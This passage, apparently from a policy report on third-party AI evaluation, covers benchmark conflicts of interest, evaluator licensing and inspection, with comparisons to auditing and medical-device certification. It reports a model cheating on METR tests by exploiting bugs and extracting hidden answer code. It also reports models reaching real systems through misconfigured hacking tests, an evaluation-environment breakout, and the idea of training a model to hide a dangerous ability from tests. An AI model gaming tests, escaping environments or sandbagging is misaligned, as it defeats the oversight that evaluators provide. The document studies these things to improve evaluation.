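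A second team would then repeat a random sample of the jobs with the same access and time, without knowing what the first team had found or who had paid for the work. Repeating a test is easier with AI than with pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can store the exact version of a model that the first team tested. The second team could work after the model's release, so the experiment wouldn't delay it.

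If the second team found a serious ability that the first had not, the researchers would count this as a miss. If it found no such ability, the first team might still have been wrong, since both could have overlooked the same thing. Including a few models with weaknesses planted by the researchers would help, because they would then know the right answer. Small differences between the teams' scores should not count as misses, since two honest teams will rarely get identical results.

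The number of jobs needed is large but not impossible. Suppose evaluators missed something serious in 29% of jobs under the ordinary arrangement and the alternative cut that by 80%, as in the Gujarat figures. Repeating about 40 jobs in each group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the alternative only halved the misses, researchers would need about 125 in each group. Both estimates are too low if the same few firms do all the work, because one unusually careful firm could then affect many results.

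If the six developers each released four models a year and had each model tested for four risks, there would be 96 jobs a year. That would be enough to compare the two complete arrangements and detect an effect as large as Gujarat's within a year, but not a much smaller one. Separating the effect of payment from that of the power to rehire would require two more groups: one in which the developer pays but a lottery decides who gets the next job, and one in which the fund pays but the developer decides. With 40 repeated jobs in each of the four groups, the experiment would take nearly two years.

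Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public studies of audit quality, and this experiment would qualify. The developers would have to give up any control over whether the results were published. The researchers should also name any developer that declined to take part or rejected the evaluator it drew. The developers with the most influence over their evaluators would have the most to lose from the experiment, and if they dropped out unnoticed, payment would look less harmful than it is.

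## Does owning the test change the findings?

An evaluator chosen by lottery and paid from a central fund might still run a test that it wrote itself. Suppose Tern has spent two years building a benchmark of hacking challenges and uses it on Castor's model. Tern may not care whether the model scores well, but it wants readers to believe the score. Psychologists have found that authors tend to report better results for their own tests than outsiders do, although nobody has established why. In AI, owners with something to gain are easy to find, but there is much less evidence that their interests have changed a score.

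### What an owner stands to gain

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) lists ways psychologists can profit from tests that predict violence. They can sell manuals and scoring sheets, run training courses and work as expert witnesses. A successful test also attracts research funding and helps their careers. Tern could likewise charge licence fees for its benchmark, or use its reputation to raise money from investors.

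An AI developer that owns or pays for a test may also benefit from seeing the questions before its competitors do, because it could train its model on them. The owner may sell a product that fixes the faults its test finds. If Tern sold a filter against misuse, it would gain from a test that most unfiltered models failed. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark that names and scores 11 commercial systems, comes from employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses.

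These interests don't all push scores in the same direction. A firm that sells filters wants low scores, while an owner that depends on licence fees mainly wants people to keep using the test.

Owners can also affect a ranking without meaning to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, chose five models and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Those models start at a disadvantage, so any new model looks better by comparison.

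### Psychologists who study their own tests

Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, examined three tests that predict whether offenders will commit more crimes, including the Static-99, which the experts in Murrie's experiment also used. The correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.37 in studies by the tests' own authors and 0.28 in studies by outsiders. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores accounted for about 14% and 8% of the variation in reoffending, respectively.

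The gap remained when Blair and colleagues left out the studies that first validated each test. They found no other feature of the studies' design or samples that made a significant difference.

Singh, Grann and Fazel later looked at nine tests and 30,165 people, and included unpublished studies. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds that a test flags someone who goes on to offend with the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in studies by a test's designers (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent studies (2.45 to 3.88). If a test flagged half of the people who don't go on to offend, it would flag about 86% of those who do under the designers' ratio and about 75% under the independent ratio.

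This result is less solid than it looks. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. When the researchers controlled for the type of crime and the offenders' age and ethnicity, the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). They also found no clear effect when they counted people at moderate risk as low-risk instead of high-risk. The effect was significant only among journal articles, but just two of the designers' samples came from anywhere else, which is too few to show whether journals differ from other sources.

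Some of the tests' authors have disputed the effect. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who helped to write two of the tests that Blair and colleagues studied, reanalysed the evidence in 2010. They added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar accuracy whether or not a test's author took part. A master's thesis supervised by the designers of other tests reached a similar conclusion. Singh, Grann and Fazel object that neither review included a proper significance test. Test designers with an interest in the answer wrote or supervised both reviews, but removing overlapping samples was still an improvement.

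### Bias or better administration?

Test authors may get better results because they use their tests properly. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, point out that authors know their tests well, so they may score people more accurately and take more care to keep raters consistent. Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) suggest this explanation for the Level of Service tests, a widely used family that includes one Andrews and Bonta designed. Correlations between these tests' scores and reoffending rose from the 0.20s to the 0.40s when studies had both a longer follow-up and researchers with an allegiance to the tests.

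The less innocent explanations involve what authors do after the scoring. They may leave a disappointing study unpublished, or report only the measures that came out well. They may also favour the test without noticing as they make many small decisions, such as which unusual cases to exclude. Lilienfeld and Jones add that researchers usually look for mistakes after a result they didn't want, but not after one they did. They cite a study of medical trials which found that 32% of the authors who said they had reported every outcome had left out at least one mentioned in their own methods section.

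Singh, Grann and Fazel checked whether rater training or agreement between raters explained the gap, and found that neither did. But rater training was reported for only 37 of the samples, so this is weak evidence against the innocent explanation.

An experiment could test whether better administration or selective reporting explains why authors' studies report better results. Researchers could give the same 500 old case files to a test's authors, to outsiders whom the authors had trained, and to outsiders who had only read the manual. Nobody scoring the files would know which offenders had reoffended, and a third party would compare the scores with criminal records, using an analysis fixed in advance. If the trained outsiders matched the authors and the others did worse, better administration would explain the gap. If all three groups did equally well, but authors' published studies continued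 to report better results, selective reporting would be the more likely cause.

Even if the explanation is innocent and a test works best when its author runs it, ordinary users will get worse results than the author reports.

Software runs most AI benchmarks, so careless hand scoring is less of a risk. But someone still has to choose the software around the model and how long the model may work, and the test's owner may know which settings suit the test. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much these choices can matter.

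### FrontierMath's sponsor

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, without naming its sponsor. Late that year, OpenAI reported a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model, and Epoch then revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

An online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

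Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November announcement but didn't receive until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that much. Epoch apologised for its poor communication and promised to tell future contributors about sponsors and data access before they start work, and to publish this information. It has since listed OpenAI's access alongside some of its results.

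OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. In its reply to the post, Epoch noted that OpenAI employees had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out", meaning kept out of training. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the held-back problems.

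Later OpenAI models provide some evidence on whether access helps. The table draws on Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
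| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the visible problems in the lower tiers, but Epoch says neither of that model's differences is statistically significant.

The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier than the visible ones, which could hide an advantage for OpenAI's models on the visible problems. Comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models would help reveal it. Suppose OpenAI's model solved 40% of the visible problems and 50% of the held-back ones, while a rival solved 25% and 50%. The visible problems would be harder for both, but OpenAI's model would have scored 15 points higher on them than the rival's results predict.

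That comparison would not reveal every benefit to OpenAI. The company could use the visible problems to measure progress and decide what to work on, without training a model on them. If this improved the model's maths in general, the model would do better on the held-back problems too.

OpenAI's late disclosure is well documented, but nobody has shown that its access inflated o3's score. Epoch's results differed from OpenAI's, though Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests OpenAI may have used better software, more computing power or a different set of problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats the affair as a warning that powerful institutions use benchmarks for their own ends, while accepting that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

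Researchers have looked for favouritism more directly in a much less prominent benchmark, *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand which versions of a software package are compatible. Several companies' models proposed the questions. No model did significantly better on questions from its own company's models, and Google's Gemini did significantly worse (70.0% against 83.9%). With only 60 questions from each company, the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

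### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

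Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. To show this, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

The company behind the site, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. If 27 identical models each had a 95% margin of error of 21 points, roughly the margin in the experiment, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. These figures are roughly compatible, because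 more votes reduce the noise. Arena adds that the boost disappears as new votes come in.

The researchers' largest estimate is less convincing. They simulated a gain of around 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for 20. A technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary.

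Arena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing, but not of hiding the other models' scores. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the fact that developers could enter dozens of versions and publish the winner without telling the public how the others had done.

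Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site.

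Both sides of this dispute had an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena needs the largest developers to keep supplying models. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the site, which has since become a company and raised venture capital. That funding can't explain earlier decisions, unless the founders were already hoping for it, but investors now stand to lose if people stop trusting the ranking.

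Arena says every developer could test as many versions as Arena's systems could handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine. However, Singh, Nan and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published under Arena's earlier name, states that all developers may test several versions. It marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the effect of luck. The policy still sets no fixed limit on private versions and doesn't require developers to publish the scores of versions they withdraw.

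### A competitor audits SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI has found fault with two coding benchmarks, one of which it helped to create. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it criticised a test it had published in August 2024. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found faults in at least 59.4% of them. Because of that selection, this rate does not apply to the whole test, of which the faulty problems it found make up about 16%. Epoch AI had earlier judged the test's error rate to be relatively low.

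OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which belongs to Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Over eight months, the best models went from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the audit may have missed faults in them.

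OpenAI's models are ranked on this test, so OpenAI could gain by discrediting it, especially if a rival were ahead. But the faults it reported don't all favour OpenAI. Some tasks reject correct solutions, which lowers models' scores, while others accept incomplete ones, which raises scores. OpenAI also had to retract its own recommendation, which was embarrassing. And it uses coding tests to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, so it had a legitimate reason to want accurate tests.

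Other evidence supports some of OpenAI's doubts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' history. Scale AI says that human experts turn each task's raw material into a problem statement and a list of requirements, but it doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the audit. The tasks are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples without relying on a competitor's account.

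### Which remedies would help?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but people don't always comply. Singh, Grann and Fazel found 25 studies in which a test's designer or translator had taken part. None of the studies disclosed the conflict, although 6 of the 16 journals asked authors to do so. *IBIB* does much better. It states who employs its authors, leaves out the company's internal results, and says that they took no free access or credits from the companies that supply the models. It also acknowledges that readers can't fully check a benchmark whose questions are private. Readers who see a disclosure know to be careful, but they still don't know how much to adjust a score.

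Held-back questions can show whether a developer has trained on the answers. They work best if the owner chooses them at random and no developer can see them. In Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, OpenAI had the held-back problems but not the solutions, and it could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Held-back questions don't address private testing or broken tasks.

Equal access would help with public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, but an equal right to run private tests still favours developers with more models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of private versions each developer can test at a time, such as to three, and permanently publishing every score. For tests of dangerous abilities, equal access should mean that no developer sees the questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to fail or refuse those particular questions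 while leaving the underlying ability intact.

A body with no stake in the result can repeat a test to catch mistakes in how the developer ran it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports that it reproduced OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4. But anyone who repeats a test with broken tasks will get the same misleading score, so the body also needs to inspect the tasks. This takes a lot of work. Reviewing each of the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro five times took 1,430 reviews.

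Lilienfeld and Jones suggest a cheaper option when the critics have interests too. People on both sides run a study together and agree beforehand what would count for or against the test. Arena and Cohere could have agreed to enter 20 identical models, collect 3,000 votes for each and publish every score. That would have measured the effect of luck, and neither side would have had to trust the other's simulation.

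### Do American rules cover ownership of a test?

None of the American measures lists owning a test as a conflict of interest, but AB 1405's independence rule might cover it indirectly. According to the digest on CalMatters, that rule covers any "other interest or relationship" as well as financial, business and employment ties. An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, mentioned only a financial interest in the auditee. The final wording is broad enough to include an interest in a test, but neither the agency nor a court has decided whether it does.

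Whether the agency would consider Tern independent would probably depend on Castor's connection to the benchmark. If Tern owned a popular benchmark and Castor had no connection with it, the agency might see little reason to doubt Tern's independence. If Castor had paid for the benchmark and could see the questions, the agency would have a much stronger case for doubting it, because Tern would also have a business relationship with the company it was auditing. But the law may not apply to Tern at all if Tern only measures a model's capabilities, as most benchmarks do.

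The FRONTIER Act's bar on financial interests between auditor and developer might cover licence fees that Castor paid to Tern, but not Tern's wish to protect its benchmark's reputation. SB 813 offers the most practical way to address this, since applicants for designation must state which benchmarks they plan to use. When California's agency writes the application rules, it could also ask who owns each benchmark, who paid for it and which developers have seen the questions.

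## Do qualifications and licences make evaluations better?

An application form can show who owns a benchmark, but not whether Tern will run it well. That matters in AI evaluation because an evaluator's choices can greatly change the result, and a careless set-up can also harm outsiders. Evidence from other trades suggests that qualifications prevent some poor work, but that checking finished work prevents more.

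### How much the administrator can change

Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model run in two harnesses, which differed in what the model could keep from one step to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long sessions.

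The adapter mattered more than how much reasoning the testers let the model do. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web points out that this is 34 points above its best standard result. An administrator who ran only the standard harness at the low setting could have reported 17.5% without making an error.

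The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter is usually better for testing dangerous abilities, because an attacker will use whatever works best. A good evaluator should know this, but a novice might copy the settings from a public leaderboard and report a reassuringly low score.

Scoring can matter just as much. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

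| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

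Skill clearly helped here, because an evaluator that missed the cheating would have reported a horizon of over 270 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that scoring has to resist gaming by the model, which is especially hard when the model can run code or use the internet. But once METR had found the cheating, no qualification could have settled which figure to use. By publishing all three figures, METR at least let readers see how much depended on the choice.

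A licence would not by itself have made METR more independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, the security firm that later gave Astra its hacking challenges. The models had instructions to treat the exercise as a simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

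Irregular was responsible for the test environment. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm left internet access on by mistake and gave a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which can involve thousands of simulations.

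The developers were responsible for checking what they had bought. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew that the machines were online, though either could have tested the connections beforehand or monitored the logs. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

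A licensing office would probably have approved Irregular, which had specialist staff and worked for four of the leading developers. An exam can test whether engineers know how to isolate a machine, but not whether they will check the isolation when they are busy. A licence could still have helped if it had required a signed check of every environment before use.

After OpenAI disclosed a separate breakout from one of its own test environments, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 completed test runs and within two days found three incidents, the earliest from April. The search was hard because, by Irregular's count, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents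 Anthropic had found by then involved evaluations built by the same outside partner.

The public learned about the problem slowly. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported in August that the firm would not say whether other clients were affected. Google's incidents became public in September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular had told the developers in late July that their models were involved, but the four companies made their disclosures over seven weeks. Irregular says it timed its account to follow its customers' statements. A licence could require an evaluator to report such a failure to the regulator within days, whatever its clients preferred.

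The regulator would also need records to inspect. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for buyers of AI tests, asks whether an evaluator that finds a faulty configuration three months later could tell a client whether that client's runs were affected. Irregular now plans to agree each set-up with its customers and document it, and wants evaluators to recheck their environments before every run.

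### Who may buy a psychological test?

Psychologists have restricted who may run a test for much longer. In 1950, the American Psychological Association (APA) divided tests into three levels according to the training they required. Many publishers still use versions of this scheme. Pearson's *Qualifications* says that the company gives each of its professional tests a level of A, B or C and sells it to people whose credentials match. PAR's *Questions About Qualification Levels?* (2015) says that anyone may buy its Level A products, while Level B requires a relevant four-year degree and coursework in testing.

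The scheme has worked badly at times. Simner (1994), in *Recommendations by the Canadian Psychological Association for Improving the North American Safeguards*, examined 17 companies' catalogues of tests used in education. Only six companies used the three levels. Of the 27 tests that appeared in more than one catalogue, 18 had a company that required less training than another. Three companies sold the Strong Interest Inventory, a careers test, as a Level B product. One required the equivalent of a master's degree, while the other two accepted a single college course in measurement.

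Fourteen of the 17 companies asked buyers about their training, but nine of those 14 exempted some buyers, often because of their occupation. They frequently exempted teachers, although only five of 33 Canadian teacher-training faculties required future elementary teachers to take a course in measurement. AI evaluators could exploit similar gaps if several states or private bodies issued credentials with the same name but different requirements.

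Psychologists then tried to define what test users need to be able to do. Moreland and co-authors (1995) started from a widespread view that credentials and job titles were inadequate for screening test buyers. In *Assessment of Test User Qualifications*, they analysed the work itself, listed 86 competencies and identified seven factors behind much of the misuse of tests. *APA's Guidelines for Test User Qualifications* (Turner, DeMers and colleagues, 2001) describes the APA's later guidelines, which combine general knowledge of measurement with the skills needed in particular settings, such as courts or hospitals. The guidelines are advisory and do not license test users. Groves and colleagues use much the same reasoning to propose separate tracks for AI assessors.

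Some evidence suggests that training makes assessors more consistent. In *Evaluator Differences in Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Factor and Facet Scores*, Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues (2014) studied 14 evaluators who had scored 558 offenders for psychopathy in ordinary practice. Some evaluators gave much higher scores than others, even after the researchers adjusted for offenders' self-reported antisocial traits. The differences were smaller among the 11 evaluators who had attended a training workshop. This is suggestive at best, because only three evaluators were untrained and training was not randomly assigned.

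Experiments on people who rate job performance provide better evidence. In one kind of training, raters practise on examples and learn how their ratings differ from experts'. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch et al., 2012) combined the results of many studies and found that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. AI evaluators could train in the same way by scoring a shared set of transcripts for cheating or dangerous advice.

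But training doesn't remove every kind of disagreement. The experts in Murrie's experiment had all just been trained in the tests, and they still favoured the side they thought had hired them. Training may help evaluators apply the same scoring rule without making them independent of the client.

Restricting sales helps publishers keep test questions secret, which protects a valuable product, and can create demand for training courses that publishers also sell. But strict limits turn away buyers. A psychologist quoted by Simner complained that publishers "aren't motivated to slow down sales by requiring training". A publisher may therefore want limits but not want to enforce them strictly, which would be consistent with the exemptions in the catalogues.

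The Canadian working group thought that an organisation with no commercial ties to the tests should assign the levels, but doubted that anyone had the resources to do it. One reference work had listed 477 new or revised tests in about three years. The group instead proposed classifying buyers by how they would use the tests, with the strictest requirements for those making decisions about others and lighter ones for researchers. For AI, this would resemble the compromise in which anyone may test a model but only qualified bodies may issue findings with legal effect.

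### What licensing does to quality

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations and found little evidence that stricter rules improve quality. The Obama administration's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed 12 studies and found that only two linked stricter licensing to better quality. Farronato and colleagues' *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020) examined an online market for home repairs and found that customers cared about prices and reviews but paid little attention to licences. Stricter state rules were associated with higher prices but not with higher customer satisfaction.

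Licensing can work when many practitioners lack basic skills. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, and examiners could test for precautions known to save lives, such as keeping hands and instruments clean.

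An examiner could check whether an AI evaluator knows how to isolate a test machine, look for cheating and report the software around the model. Those requirements would exclude some people who shouldn't be running dangerous tests. The ability to find a new kind of weakness may matter most in a frontier evaluation, but it would be much harder to test.

The disappointing results of licensing in other trades may also be a poor guide to AI evaluation. Customers can tell whether a plumber has stopped a leak, so reviews may do much of what a licence is supposed to do. Readers of an AI evaluation can rarely judge the work that way, so licensing could help more. For the same reason, customer satisfaction is a poor measure of whether licensing has helped. Company audits are a closer comparison, because investors can't easily judge an auditor's work.

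### When inspectors started checking audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, required auditors of listed companies to register with it, and let its inspectors examine samples of their completed audits. The board inspected audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and those with 100 or fewer at least every three years.

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing US public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) of 2002. On average, the auditors that left had complied less with the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board than those that stayed, and reviewers and inspectors had found more severe problems in their work. Their clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to warn investors that a company might not survive the next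 year.

Accountants already needed a licence before 2002, so licensing had not kept the weaker firms out. DeFond and Lennox conclude that the prospect of inspection encouraged them to leave. However, the Act also changed other things, including the cost of audits and the services auditors could sell to their clients. Some firms may have left because they had too few listed clients to justify the paperwork. The new auditors may also have issued more warnings because they were more cautious rather than more accurate.

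*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of inspection. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors into their countries, so auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States worked under similar American rules but didn't all face inspection. Auditors who faced inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that the possibility of inspection changes how auditors work.

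Inspections work less well if auditors know in advance what inspectors will look at. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after its staff obtained confidential lists of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised some of the files before the inspections. An inspector of AI evaluations should therefore choose which runs to examine only after the evaluator has handed over all its records.

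### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and employed many licensed accountants. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses in partnerships connected to Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001.

Carl Bass belonged to the group at Andersen, Enron's auditor, that advised the firm's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. He objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from any role in the audit. The firm had the expertise to question the accounts but let its client influence who used it. A competence exam for AI evaluators wouldn't prevent this kind of interference, but a rule against clients having individual evaluators removed might.

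Before the PCAOB existed, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable report around the time of Enron's collapse. A firm that expects its competitors to review it in turn has some reason to be lenient. AI evaluation could have the same problem if a handful of evaluators inspected each other's reports.

The threat of punishment didn't prevent the failure either. In June 2001, Andersen paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of another company, Waste Management. Enron was paying Andersen that much about every seven weeks. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. If the risk of losing the entire business didn't deter Andersen, a bigger fine would hardly have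 helped. The partners who handled Enron may have thought they were unlikely to be caught, or cared more about what the account did for their own careers than about a loss they would share with thousands of colleagues.

### The PIP breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, was the notified body for the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From 1997, it assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

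TÜV Rheinland announced its visits to PIP in advance, so employees could hide the industrial silicone and the records of its purchase. The assessors didn't test finished implants. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and discovered the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland was qualified to check a quality system, and argued that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The main failure was therefore in what the law required the assessor to inspect. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

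An AI developer could also show its evaluator something different from what it sells, such as a model with a stricter filter. Tern could guard against this by opening an ordinary customer account without telling Castor and repeating some of its tests, as an inspector might buy an implant from a hospital supplier. Before release, Tern would need another safeguard, such as a cryptographic fingerprint to prove that Castor later deploys the same files Tern tested.

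Liability worked slowly in this case. French courts reached conflicting decisions about TÜV Rheinland for years, and the Paris appeal court did not find it negligent until 2021. By then, PIP had been closed for more than a decade. Compensation matters to injured patients, but a penalty that might arrive 11 years later gives an inspector little reason to spend an extra day on an inspection.

### Which part does the work?

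The evidence favours inspection of finished work over entry requirements or liability. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, small American auditors had licences, and TÜV Rheinland had government approval. In each case, the problems were found or reduced when someone independent checked the readings, the audit files or the product. Anthropic likewise found the misconfigured AI tests by reading the records.

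Entry requirements can still be useful. Famous failures by qualified firms don't show how many mistakes unqualified ones would have made, and licensing worked for midwives. A short list of basic requirements is worth having, especially for tests that could damage other people's computers. Inspectors can also use an official list of evaluators to know whom to inspect. But each additional requirement shrinks an already small supply of evaluators, so a regulator should be able to say what mistake that requirement prevents.

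Liability is harder to judge from these cases, because disasters it prevented don't appear in the record. But it also depends on inspection, since an evaluator whose mistakes go unnoticed never faces a claim.

The Californian register falls short on this measure because AB 1405 relies on complaints and does not set up routine inspections of completed audits. The agency could start by having a different team repeat the most important steps of a random 5% of audits each year. That team would need the transcripts, the settings and, where possible, the stored model.

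### A test with planted faults

An experiment could show whether this reasoning holds for AI. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed, but it had less access to the model and its training data, so the exercise is better evidence about the effect of access than about the effect of qualifications.

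A larger version could give every team the same access and two weeks to work. Researchers would plant ten faults in an open-weight model and its safeguards, such as a filter that fails in one language or a hacking ability that appears only after long effort. They would also plant faults in the test itself, such as a task that rewards cheating, or a machine that is supposed to be offline but connects to a harmless decoy. Each team would also examine a clean version, without being told which version was clean, so that reporting every possible problem would count against the team.

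A lottery would decide which teams had to take a training course and pass an exam before starting. A second lottery would decide which teams were told that inspectors would repeat part of their work and publish any serious mistakes. With 36 teams, nine would get both, nine only the training, nine only the inspection warning, and nine neither. Researchers could compare the 18 trained teams with the 18 untrained ones, then regroup the same 36 to measure the effect of inspection. If the share of faults found typically varied by 20 percentage points from team to team, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 20 points.

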